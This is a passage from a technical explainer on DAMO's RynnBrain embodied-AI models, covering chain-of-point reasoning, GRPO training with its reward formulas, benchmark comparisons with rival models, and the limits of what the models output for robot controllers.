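General-purpose models have also caught up with specialized navigators. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on 100 episodes each from R2R-CE and RxR-CE. The model used the training routes to write notes for itself on landmarks, strategy and when to stop, but its weights didn't change. It succeeded on 80% of the R2R-CE episodes and 82% of the RxR-CE ones. With only 100 episodes per test, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, but even the low end of that range is far above RynnBrain-Nav's score.

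In separate runs that allowed up to ten times the usual number of moves, GPT-6-Astra reached success rates of 88% and 90%. In those same runs, it had already reached 85% and 84% by the normal limit.

Stopping is still hard for GPT-6-Astra when it has no notes from training routes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested it without such notes on 50 R2R-CE episodes and found that it could match landmarks to the directions correctly but still fail to make progress or stop in the right place.

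GPT-6-Astra's scores also come from a simulator that pauses while the model runs. On a real wheeled robot, the model completed only 9 of 23 navigation and search trials, although these were different tasks and it was given no demonstrations. Smaller models have a speed advantage. The Qwen team ran the 4B Qwen-RobotNav on a computer carried by a four-legged robot, and it produced a new path about five times a second. RynnBrain-Nav is twice that size, and DAMO hasn't reported its speed on a robot.

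## What is chain-of-point reasoning, and how was RynnBrain-CoP trained to do it?

RynnBrain-CoP writes out its reasoning before it answers, adding a frame number and coordinates whenever it names an object or area. DAMO trained it from the 8B base model in two stages. In the first, it learned from examples in which a much larger model wrote the text and people provided the coordinates. In the second, it answered about 30,000 questions many times each, and formulas scored how well the coordinates in its final answers, but not those in its reasoning, matched human annotations.

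### Lifting a pillow

Language models often do better on hard questions if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. When the question is about a picture, however, a phrase like "the pillow on the left" may fit several pillows, and the model has to find the right one again each time the phrase comes up. In chain-of-point reasoning, the model writes down an object's location in the picture along with its name.

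In an example from the technical report, the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. The input is a video, and RynnBrain-CoP does all its work on frame 7. Its reasoning takes about 100 words:

| Step in the reasoning | What the model marks |
|---|---|
| Find the sofa | An area, by four points: (940, 939), (559, 612), (806, 808), (530, 681) |
| Search the sofa and find two patterned pillows with cartoon faces | The sofa again, and a box from (213, 185) to (480, 489) |
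| Choose the pillow on the far left, as the instruction requires | The same box |
| Decide that a soft object is best grasped by its main body | Nothing |
| Put the final point on the pillow's surface | The same box |

It then gives its answer:

`<affordance><frame 7>, (347, 369)</affordance>`

The point is halfway across the box and about 60% of the way down, so it is on the main body of the pillow, as the reasoning requires. The base model would have produced a point like this directly from the instruction.

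The example also shows that the model's words and marked locations can match only loosely. The reasoning mentions two pillows but gives only one box, then gives the same box for the pillow on the far left. The instruction depends on comparing the pillows' positions, but the coordinates don't show that comparison. If the model had marked both pillows, it could have compared their left edges, and a reader could have checked its choice.

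In the chopsticks example from the first section, RynnBrain-CoP marks the chopsticks in frame 2 and the metal rack in frame 5, then draws the whole path in frame 2. The rack is towards the lower right of frame 5, but the path ends near the middle of frame 2, so the model can't copy the endpoint from its reasoning. The mark in frame 5 can help it identify the rack, but it still has to work out where the rack is in frame 2.

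### Other ways to reason about pictures

Dang and colleagues contrast their method with three others. Most models reason about images entirely in words. Some can also enlarge part of the image with a tool, and a few draw new pictures as they reason. Dang and colleagues object that enlarging a region helps a model recognize things but leaves its reasoning detached from physical space, and that the drawn pictures can contain things that aren't there.

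Enlarging a region gives the model more detail, which chain-of-point reasoning does not. RynnBrain-CoP only writes numbers, so if a pen is 20 pixels wide in the video, writing down its position doesn't make it any clearer. However, RynnBrain-CoP needs no extra tool and doesn't have to process any new images.

The closest forerunners are models that write coordinates while they reason, which Dang and colleagues don't discuss. According to *GroundingVLN* (2026), which describes a navigation model, ViGoRL was already tying each reasoning step to image coordinates in 2025. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025), from three months before the RynnBrain report, gives a formal definition of this kind of reasoning. At step t, the model produces a piece of text rₜ and a mark gₜ together:

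(rₜ, gₜ) ~ π(· | Q, I, Rₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, Q is the question, I is the image, and Rₜ₋₁ is all the earlier reasoning, including its marks. Each mark is a point, a line or a region.

Pointing while reasoning was therefore an established idea by February 2026, and DAMO extended it to video. RynnBrain-CoP takes a whole video instead of the single image I, and every mark includes the number of a frame the model has chosen. The reasoning also ends in something a robot could use, such as a point to grasp or a path to follow.

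*GroundingVLN* criticizes ViGoRL and similar methods for working mostly on single images and losing track of which object is which as the viewpoint changes. RynnBrain-CoP solves part of this problem because it can mark things in different frames. But its format doesn't give objects ID numbers, so if it marks a cup in frame 2 and a cup in frame 5, only the wording indicates whether they are the same cup.

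Other groups have since published similar methods. The model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) writes a box whenever its reasoning mentions an object. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) describes models that tag each important object with a point or a box. In its tests, points worked better for counting, and the two were about equally good for spatial reasoning. RynnBrain-CoP uses both, with boxes for objects and points for areas.

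For DAMO's own July update, Li and colleagues instead added a new collection of reasoning examples, RynnBrain-Thinking, to the base models' training data to match the way Qwen3.5 reasons. They don't say whether the examples contain coordinates.

### Stage one: learning from worked examples

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. DAMO started with questions from the base model's training data that already had a correct area, affordance point or trajectory, and added the reasoning that should lead to it. This took three steps:

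1. Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model with about 30 times as many parameters as RynnBrain-CoP, received the instruction and the video frames and drafted the reasoning. It put square brackets around anything that might have a location, such as "[white flower-patterned wallpaper]".
2. A model of DAMO's own sorted the bracketed phrases into objects and areas.
3. People checked the reasoning and the sorting. For each phrase, they chose the frame that showed the thing most clearly, then drew a box around an object or placed several points on an area.

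DAMO then inserted the frame numbers and coordinates into the text after each phrase. In a finished example, a model wrote most of the text and people supplied the locations. This division of labour is sensible because a large general model can write out steps cheaply but is less reliable at marking exact places.

The human step also filters out some errors, because nobody can draw a box around a lamp that the draft mentions but the video doesn't show. Dang and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as "hallucination-resistant". That fairly describes the training examples, but the trained model could still invent a lamp and write a plausible box for it.

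Errors could also arise because the drafting model apparently didn't receive the correct answer. Its reasoning could lead to the right-hand pillow when the stored answer was a point on the left-hand one. The people checking the draft had to notice such conflicts, and Dang and colleagues don't report how many drafts the checkers corrected or threw out.

DAMO doesn't report the number of examples either. It describes people choosing frames from a video, which suggests that it used the hand-labelled clips from the base model's training. That would give at most 18,000 examples, or about 140 updates at the batch size of 128, but this is only a guess.

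DAMO trained all the model's weights in one pass through the examples. The peak learning rate for the language model and projector was 1 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate for the 8B base model and half the rate for RynnBrain-Nav. The vision encoder again had a lower rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The settings allowed up to 2,048 frames at two per second, or about 17 minutes of video, but the input, including the reasoning, had to fit into 16,384 tokens. A 17-minute video would leave about eight tokens per frame, far too few to show a cup handle, so most of the training clips must have been much shorter.

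This stage used the same next-token loss as the base model's training, so the loss again didn't depend on how far off a wrong coordinate was. The answer also contributes little to the loss because it is a small part of the text. If the reasoning takes 400 tokens and the answer takes 20, and every token counts equally, only about 5% of the loss comes from the answer. A model can therefore become very good at imitating the style of the reasoning while its final points improve only a little. The second stage addresses both problems by scoring only the answer and giving partial credit for a near miss.

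### Stage two: five answers to each question

With DAgger, RynnBrain-Nav also learned from its own behaviour, but an expert supplied the correct moves. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score, called the reward, and has to find better answers by trying different ones.

A reward of 0.7 would be good on a hard question but poor on an easy one, so training compares each reward with an estimate of what to expect. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to make this estimate. DAMO used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Dang and colleagues cite from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the estimate. Doing without a critic saves memory and makes training simpler.

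RynnBrain-CoP gave five answers to each question, each with its own reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The advantage of answer i measures how much better it is than the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / (std(r₁, …, r₅) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation of the five rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

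Suppose the five rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.056, so the standard deviation is √0.056 ≈ 0.237.

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.27 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.42 |
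| 5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.69 |

Training then makes answers 1, 2 and 4 more likely and answers 3 and 5 less likely. (Some software divides by four instead of five when it averages the squares, which would make all the advantages about 11% smaller.)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it responds to differences within the group, however small they are. If four answers score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the last one's advantage is 2.0, higher than any in the table. If all five score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Both cases are common when a question is very easy.

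The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, also limits how far the model can change:

J = average of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ) − β · KL]

The ratio ρᵢ compares how likely answer i is now with how likely it was when the model produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28, which is the most natural reading of DAMO's reported clipping range of 0.2 to 0.28. For answer 1 in the table, the first term can rise to 1.28 × 1.27 ≈ 1.62, so there is nothing to gain from raising the answer's probability by more than 28%. For answer 5, the incentive to lower its probability ends once it has become 20% less likely. The upper limit is slightly further from 1 than the lower limit, which gives good but unusual answers more room to become common.

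KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model from the end of the first stage. DAMO set its weight, β, to 0.02. This small penalty helps keep the model's reasoning readable as training increases its rewards.

DAMO went through the 30,000 questions ten times, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The model answered each question five times per pass, which gave 1.5 million answers to score with the formulas. If each batch contained 128 questions, training took about 2,300 updates.

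### Scoring a trajectory

Each kind of answer has its own reward formula. Before applying the formula, DAMO converts all coordinates from the 0–1000 scale to a 0–1 scale, so 100 units become 0.1.

For trajectories, the reward uses the discrete Fréchet distance. The usual analogy is a person and a dog on a leash, each following their own path from start to finish. They can wait for each other but can't go back. The distance is the shortest leash that would let both finish. In the discrete version, they hop from point to point.

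DAMO first replaces the points on both paths with the same number of evenly spaced ones, so it doesn't matter whether the model drew its path with four points or ten. If pᵢ is a point on the model's path and gⱼ a point on the annotated one, the leash needed to get as far as that pair is

c(i, j) = max(‖pᵢ − gⱼ‖, min(c(i−1, j), c(i, j−1), c(i−1, j−1)))

The min picks the best of the three ways to arrive at the pair: the dog moved, the person moved, or both did. The max lengthens the leash if the two are now further apart than at any earlier point. The value for the last pair is the distance D, and the reward is

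r = exp(−λD)

This equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the paths move apart.

As an example, suppose the annotated path for moving a cup runs straight across the image, and the model's path starts in the right place but drifts downwards:

| | Annotated path | Model's path | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.40) | 0 |
| Middle | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.45) | 0.05 |
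| End | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.50) | 0.10 |

The two ends are always paired, so the leash must be at least 0.10. That length is also enough for the rest of the path, so D is 0.10. The worst part of the path determines the result, so the perfect start doesn't improve it.

The order of the points matters too, because a robot following the path in reverse would try to pick up the cup from the place where it should end up. If the model drew the annotated path exactly but from right to left, every point would lie on the correct line, so a measure based only on distance to the nearest point would score it as perfect. The Fréchet distance would be 0.4, because the two starting points are that far apart.

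The constant λ determines how quickly the reward falls, and Dang and colleagues don't give its value. For the drifting path, the reward would be 0.90 if λ were 1, 0.61 if it were 5 and 0.37 if it were 10.

The missing value of λ matters less than it seems from these numbers, because GRPO only compares answers to the same question. Changing λ never changes their order, and it hardly changes the advantages when all the distances are small. It has more effect when some answers are far off. For five paths with distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the advantage of the best path is 0.87 if λ is 1 and 1.25 if λ is 10, so a high value puts more emphasis on precision. Anyone trying to reproduce the training would have to experiment with λ.

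### Scoring an affordance point

The reward for affordance points uses a two-way distance. One half is the average distance from each of the model's points to the nearest annotated point, which penalizes points in the wrong place. The other half is the average distance from each annotated point to the nearest of the model's points, which penalizes leaving something out:

D = ½ × (average distance from P to nearest in G + average distance from G to nearest in P)

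P is the set of points from the model and G is the set from the annotators. The reward is again exp(−λD), with a separate λ whose value Dang and colleagues also don't report.

In the pillow example, the model answered (0.347, 0.369) on this scale. Suppose annotators had marked two good places to grasp the pillow, at (0.347, 0.339) and (0.347, 0.449). These are 0.03 and 0.08 away from the model's answer.

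- From the model's point to the nearest annotated one: 0.03
- From the two annotated points to the model's point: (0.03 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.055
- Two-way distance: (0.03 + 0.055) ÷ 2 = 0.0425

The reward would be 0.96 if λ is 1 and 0.65 if it is 10. A single predicted point can't earn the full reward here, even if it matches one annotated point exactly, because it is still some distance from the other. When there is only one predicted point and one annotated point, as in the base model's affordance data, the formula gives the distance between them.

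Both distance-based rewards treat the image as a square, although most video is wider than it is tall. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 108-pixel error counts as 0.10 if it is vertical but only 0.056 if it is horizontal. Training therefore does less to correct horizontal errors.

### Scoring an area

For areas, the reward is the share of the model's points that fall inside the annotated region, with no constant to choose. Suppose the free part of a table is a square with opposite corners at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model marks (0.45, 0.65), (0.50, 0.70), (0.55, 0.75) and (0.65, 0.70). Only the first three points are inside, so the reward is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

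This formula is stricter than the other two in one way, since a point just over the edge of the table scores no better than one on the ceiling. It is also easier to exploit because, unlike the affordance reward, it doesn't check whether the points cover the region. A model that writes a single safe point in the middle of the table scores 1.0, more than one that outlines the whole free space but misplaces one point, so GRPO would favour the single point.

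It's unclear whether this happened to RynnBrain-CoP, because Dang and colleagues don't report how many points it marks before and after this stage. If it did, its answers would show as little about the size of a free space as the single points RynnBrain-Plan marks for areas.

### Choosing the 30,000 questions

The questions came from the area, affordance and trajectory data that DAMO had used to train the base model, so that model had already been trained on at least some of them with the correct answers. The new task for RynnBrain-CoP was to reach those answers through its own reasoning.

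To select the questions, DAMO had an earlier fine-tuned model answer the candidates and scored its answers from 0 to 100 using the measures from DAMO's own benchmark. It kept questions with scores between 40 and 80. Dang and colleagues explain that very easy questions don't require reasoning and that very low scores often come from unclear instructions or faulty annotations. The filter also suits GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a question when all five of its answers are equally good. Its answers are more likely to vary in quality on questions it gets partly right.

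For areas, the range means that between 40% and 80% of the points were inside the region. For affordance points, the benchmark's formula is exp(−distance), so a score of 80 corresponds to a distance of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, more than a fifth of the width of the image. In the pillow example, a point that far from the centre of the box in any direction would miss the pillow.

If DAMO applied this formula to one answer per question, the affordance questions it kept were mostly ones where the earlier model had pointed at the wrong thing. Cases where the model found the right handle but pointed slightly to one side would have scored well above 80 and been dropped. The second stage would then have taught the model more about choosing the right object than about pointing precisely. If DAMO instead averaged several attempts at each question, it could also have kept questions where the model sometimes pointed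 accurately and sometimes failed completely, since those scores could average between 40 and 80.

DAMO added some questions that the earlier model had failed by choosing the wrong frame, to improve RynnBrain-CoP's choice of frames. This works only if the reward depends on the frame number, but none of the three formulas includes it. The benchmark gives a score of zero if the chosen frame has no annotation, and DAMO probably applied the same rule during training.

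### Rewards for the answer only

Dang and colleagues write that they designed the rewards to "strictly anchor the model's reasoning in the physical world". But the reward formulas use only the final coordinates, so the boxes and points in the reasoning don't directly affect the reward.

Suppose RynnBrain-CoP answers the pillow question twice and gives (347, 369) as its final point both times. The reasoning in one answer has the correct box around the left-hand pillow, but the reasoning in the other has a box around a lamp. Both answers get the same reward and the same advantage.

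GRPO then applies that advantage to the whole text. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*, this kind of training normally spreads the reward evenly over every token, so a decisive step gets the same credit as a comma. If the answer with the lamp scores above the group's average, training makes the wrong box more likely along with the right point.

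Training still indirectly encourages correct marks. If the final point depends on the box before it, wrong boxes will usually lead to worse answers, and over many questions the model will learn to avoid them. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also helps preserve the habits from the first stage, when people made the marks. But this indirect encouragement works only to the extent that the model uses its own marks, and *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) found that many open models don't.

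DAMO could have scored the marks as well. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* also used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but it kept the locations of the objects named in the reasoning and used them in the second stage. DAMO had comparable annotations for its first-stage examples, but its second-stage questions came from the base model's training data, which includes only the final areas, points and trajectories. To score the marks in the reasoning, DAMO would have had to either have people mark the intermediate objects for those questions too or reuse the first-stage examples.

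## Does chain-of-point reasoning improve the answers?

RynnBrain-CoP averages 73.8 out of 100 on DAMO's test of pointing in video, ahead of every other reasoning model in the comparison. Its 8B base model averages 70.4 on the same tasks. Most of the gain is in drawing trajectories, while choosing affordance points did not improve. DAMO did not test whether the gain comes from the reasoning or from the extra training. In outside experiments, writing coordinates while reasoning has helped with counting, but the results for spatial questions conflict.

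### RynnBrain-Bench

The test has three tasks, one for each kind of answer RynnBrain-CoP learned to give: an affordance point, a set of area points or a trajectory. Dang and colleagues don't name the benchmark beside the scores, but it is almost certainly the pointing part of their own RynnBrain-Bench, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has the same three scores in both sets of results.

The benchmark has 12,000 questions and 3,616 clips, averaging 160 frames each, from DAMO's own first-person indoor videos. AI models drafted the questions about objects, and human annotators then checked one another's work over several rounds. Besides pointing, the benchmark covers drawing boxes around things and answering questions about objects and space.

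In the pointing tasks, a model scores zero if it chooses a frame with no annotation, however good its coordinates are. Otherwise the score depends on the task:

| Task | Score in a valid frame |
|---|---|
| Affordance | exp(−d), where d is the average distance from the model's points to the nearest annotated point |
| Area | The share of the model's points that fall inside the annotated region |
| Trajectory | exp(−λD), where D is the discrete Fréchet distance between the two paths, each first reduced to 15 evenly spaced points |

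The three scales aren't comparable. On affordances, a model that always picked a valid frame and pointed at its exact centre would average about 69 if the correct points were spread evenly over the image. A score of 90 corresponds to a typical miss of about a tenth of the image's width. The area task is scored much more strictly, since a point just outside the region gets no credit.

### The lead over other reasoning models

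DAMO ran all the rival models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. The last column below gives each model's average on the same three tasks in DAMO's general comparison of models. For Qwen3-VL, that average is for the ordinary version rather than the separate Thinking version.

| Model | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average | Average in the general comparison |
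|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 | – |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 85.3 | 47.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 35.8 | 70.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-32B | 73.2 | 39.5 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-7B | 65.3 | 38.0 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 62.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
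| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 | 58.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.1 | 9.2 | 47.8 | 40.0 | – |

Going by the thinking-mode scores, RynnBrain-CoP leads on every task and averages eight points more than the next model. Like RynnBrain, MiMo-Embodied and RoboBrain are open models made for robots, while the others are general-purpose.

Gemini's average is higher in the general comparison, where it scores 86.0 on affordances, 61.5 on areas and 72.0 on trajectories. Against those scores, RynnBrain-CoP's average lead shrinks from almost nine points to about half a point, and Gemini is ahead on both areas and trajectories. Dang and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of scores differ, or mention the higher set when they discuss RynnBrain-CoP. In July, Li and colleagues printed the higher set again, even though they had changed Gemini's scores on the other three parts of the benchmark.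 DAMO therefore seems to stand by the higher scores.

Five of the seven rivals with averages in both comparisons, including Gemini, score lower in the reasoning one. GPT-5.2 scores the same, and MiMo-Embodied gains less than a point. The 8B Qwen3-VL drops the most, from 58.8 to 41.3. Its Thinking version scores 56.7 on affordances, which is probably less than it would get by pointing at the centre of a valid frame. It must often have chosen a frame without an annotation or failed to answer in the required format.

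Other researchers have found similar drops. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen datasets and found that step-by-step reasoning consistently lowered their scores on spatial questions. The models tended to invent plausible visual details instead of describing the picture. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), which tests reasoning across several views of a scene, found no consistent benefit from thinking, and the Qwen3-VL models showed especially large differences between their thinking and non-thinking modes. Their reasoning often became long and repetitive and ended in a wrong answer or no answer at all.

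DAMO ran the rival models in thinking mode, where many of them score lower than they do without it. This is reasonable for a comparison of reasoning models, but it exaggerates RynnBrain-CoP's lead over what the same models can do. RynnBrain-CoP did avoid a common problem, since its own scores didn't fall when it learned to reason.

The rivals were also at a disadvantage because RynnBrain had trained on videos and annotations similar to the test's, and on the same output format. The order is reversed on ShareRobot-Trajectory, the RoboBrain project's own public test. RoboBrain 2.0-32B has an average path distance (lower is better) of 0.24, compared with 0.31 for the 30B-A3B RynnBrain and 0.35 for the 8B. Dang and colleagues report no results for RynnBrain-CoP on public tests.

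### The gain over the base model

Comparing RynnBrain-CoP with its own base model avoids most of these problems, because both learned the format and the type of video. Dang and colleagues don't put the two side by side. Their introduction mentions a gain of about 7% on complex tasks such as trajectory prediction, which fits the 6.7-point difference between the trajectory scores in their tables. The July models are included here too:

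| Model | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 89.4 | 54.6 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 90.5 | 59.4 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| **RynnBrain-CoP-8B** | **90.3** | **59.6** | **71.2** | **73.8** |
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 90.2 | 57.2 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 90.7 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | 91.3 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 73.9 |

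The affordance score is almost unchanged by chain-of-point training, at 90.4 before and 90.3 after. Dang and colleagues call RynnBrain-CoP the only model to pass 90 on this task and suggest that its reasoning helps to narrow down where to act, but the 8B and 30B-A3B base models also score above 90 without that training.

The gain on areas is 3.4 points. Dang and colleagues don't report how many questions each task has. If the 12,000 questions were spread evenly over the benchmark's 21 abilities, about 570 would be on areas. A 3.4-point gain on that many questions could be due to chance, but the trajectory gain would be too large for that.

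However, the 8B base model is a weak baseline for trajectories, since even the 2B model does better. Compared with the best February base model, the gain is 4.4 points instead of 6.7.

The trajectory score also combines two skills, choosing a valid frame and drawing a good path in it, and DAMO doesn't report them separately. Better frame choice alone could explain the whole gain. Suppose paths in valid frames averaged 75 both before and after chain-of-point training. If the share of valid frames rose from 86% to 95%, the overall score would rise from 64.5 to about 71. DAMO did add training questions on which an earlier model had chosen the wrong frame. Better frame choice would be useful to a robot, but it wouldn't show that the model draws better paths.

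By July, a base model could do almost as well. The 9B RynnBrain 1.1 has the same area score as RynnBrain-CoP and is 1.2 points behind on trajectories. The 9B Qwen3.5, its starting model, scores only 32.9 on areas and 45.0 on trajectories, so DAMO's training made most of the difference. For the July version, that training included an additional public trajectory dataset. This suggests that broader training can bring similar gains without a separate reasoning variant. However, reasoning may still have contributed, because the training also included general reasoning examples and the July models may reason before they answer.

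### Reasoning or extra practice

Unlike the base model, RynnBrain-CoP writes out its reasoning and was trained with reinforcement learning. It was also trained on more examples of these tasks. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

Extra training is a plausible explanation for much of the gain. The base model's training ranged from reading text to planning, and trajectories made up only 0.56 million of its 19.89 million samples. RynnBrain-CoP's further training covered only areas, affordances and trajectories. A model trained further on only these tasks might well improve without generating any reasoning.

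The reinforcement learning rewards for RynnBrain-CoP also use the same formulas as the test's scores, except for the affordance reward, which is slightly different.

Training a model on the measure used in a test is legitimate, and a path closer to the annotated one is usually better. But this training gives RynnBrain-CoP an advantage over rivals that weren't trained on the measure, and it can reward behaviour that doesn't help a robot. For example, if RynnBrain-CoP learned to mark each area with a single safe point, its area score could rise while its answers described the free space less fully.

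Testing three other versions of the model would separate the causes of the improvement. The base model, trained on the same questions with the same rewards but without reasoning, would show the effect of practice. A version that reasons only in words would show what the coordinates add. The model from the end of the first training stage would show how much reinforcement learning contributed, and DAMO must already have had it, since the second stage started from it.

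The results don't support Dang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning with coordinates is more "data-efficient and hallucination-resistant" than reasoning in words. They didn't train a words-only version on the same data, and the pointing test doesn't check whether the objects mentioned in the reasoning exist.

### The chopsticks that the path misses

If RynnBrain-CoP uses its reasoning, its answers should agree with the places it has marked. The pillow example passes this check because the final point lies inside the pillow's box, but the chopsticks example fails it.

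There, the reasoning gives a box around the chopsticks in frame 2 and twice identifies them as the start of the path. The coordinates are:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the chopsticks | 81 to 206 | 352 to 470 |
| First point of the path | 258 | 404 |

The path starts at the correct height but 52 units to the right of the box, or about 100 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. It also starts to the right of all three points that mark the chopsticks' container. Either the box is in the wrong place, or a gripper that went to the start of the path would close beside the chopsticks. The model didn't take the starting point from the location it had just generated.

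The mistake would barely lower the score if λ is 1. Suppose the annotated path starts at the centre of the box, about 0.115 away on the 0–1 scale. D is then at least 0.115, so the answer could still score as high as 89 out of 100 (e^(−0.115) ≈ 0.89), well above RynnBrain-CoP's average of 71.2. A higher λ would make the penalty larger.

The developers chose these two examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often the marks and answers disagree. For affordances, disagreements would be easy to count over the whole test by checking whether each final point lies inside the last box in the reasoning. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the model relies on its marks, because it could find the pillow once in the picture and write the same location twice.

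### Experiments that change only the coordinates

*Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* directly tests whether models rely on the points they mark. Whenever a model writes a coordinate, the researchers replace it with a random one and let the model continue. Changing the coordinates after the model has finished its reasoning would be a weaker test, because the model may already have written "so the cup is left of the plate", which would still lead to the right answer.

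The researchers tested random coordinates on four open models that reason with coordinates. On two tests of spatial reasoning, the models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so it depended little on whether the locations were right. On a counting test, two of the models lost about three points.

The same researchers also ran the kind of comparison that DAMO left out, using two sets of models trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind RynnBrain-8B. One set learned to reason in words alone, and the other learned from the same reasoning with coordinates added. Both then went through reinforcement learning. The models with coordinates did better on both counting tests, by 3.4 and 2.1 points. They were significantly worse on three of the six spatial reasoning tests, by 1.7 to 5.5 points, and not significantly better on any.

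The researchers' explanation is that coordinates help when a thing is hard to describe in words. The phrase "the pillow on the far left" is enough to identify one pillow, so its coordinates add little. But no short phrase picks out one of forty identical dots, or a place halfway along a tangled wire. In experiments with artificial puzzles, coordinates helped a great deal when the objects had no labels, and the advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers added labels.

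RynnBrain-CoP's scores fit this explanation fairly well. They didn't improve on affordances, where the thing to act on usually has a name, such as "handle" or "switch". They improved most on trajectories, where a path through empty space is much harder to put into words. This makes it more plausible that chain-of-point reasoning contributed to the trajectory gain, although extra practice could have produced the same pattern.

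The best evidence for a broader benefit comes from *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025). Its model, ViGoRL, marks a point at every reasoning step. On SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning, ViGoRL scored 12.9 points higher than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and on BLINK, another test, it scored 2.0 points higher. Versions trained without marking points did significantly worse.

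The two studies may disagree because their comparison models differed. Sarch and colleagues found that a small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning looked at fewer than two image regions per question and never went back to correct itself. Having to write a point at every step may have made ViGoRL examine more of the image. The words-only models in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* had already learned from good worked examples, so adding coordinates had less room to help.

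Like DAMO, Sarch and colleagues didn't reward their model, ViGoRL, for marking the right places as it reasoned. Human evaluators still found its marks accurate and helpful for following its reasoning. RynnBrain-CoP's marks could also be accurate, despite the chopsticks example, but DAMO hasn't measured this.

Both studies tested mostly short answers to questions about images, while RynnBrain-CoP works on video and has to answer in coordinates, so their results may not apply to it. Dang and colleagues also say chain-of-point reasoning improves counting, the task for which outside evidence is most favourable, but they report no counting scores for RynnBrain-CoP. Its weights are public, so other researchers could fill some of these gaps, for example by replacing its coordinates with random ones as it reasons and checking whether its paths get worse.

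## What must a robot's controller still work out for itself?

The controller has to work out nearly all of the motion. RynnBrain-Plan marks what to act on, RynnBrain-Nav gives the next move, and RynnBrain-CoP marks a spot or draws a path, but none of them outputs a depth, an approach direction or a grip width. With a depth sensor, the controller can use simple geometry to convert a marked point into a position in the room. In July 2026 DAMO added a gripper angle to its base models, but the controller must still work out most of the grasp. Neither of DAMO's reports describes a way to check a plan before the robot moves, detect failed steps or refuse dangerous instructions. In an outside test of failure recovery that included RynnBrain 1.1, models specialized for robots did worse than general-purpose ones.

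### What each output leaves open

Suppose a robot with legs and two arms has to cross a room and lift a pillow off a sofa. RynnBrain-Nav would output `MOVE FORWARD` until the robot reached the sofa. RynnBrain-Plan would then write a sentence telling one arm to pick up the pillow, with a box and a point. RynnBrain-CoP would reason about the pillow and answer with a point alone, such as (347, 369). The controller would still have to deal with the following:

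| | RynnBrain-Plan: a sentence with coordinates | RynnBrain-Nav: one of four moves | RynnBrain-CoP: points or a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | How far away the marked point is | How far the robot has actually moved | How far away every point is, even in mid-air |
| Approach direction | From which side the gripper reaches the object | Nothing, since the robot moves the way it faces | From which side, and how the gripper turns along the path |
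| Grip width | How far to open and how hard to close | Nothing | How far to open and how hard to close |
| Collisions | The whole movement of the arm | Whether the next step is clear | The whole movement, since a line can clear an obstacle in the image but not in the room |
| Balance | Any shift of the body as the arm reaches | Every step of a legged robot | Any shift of the body as the arm reaches |
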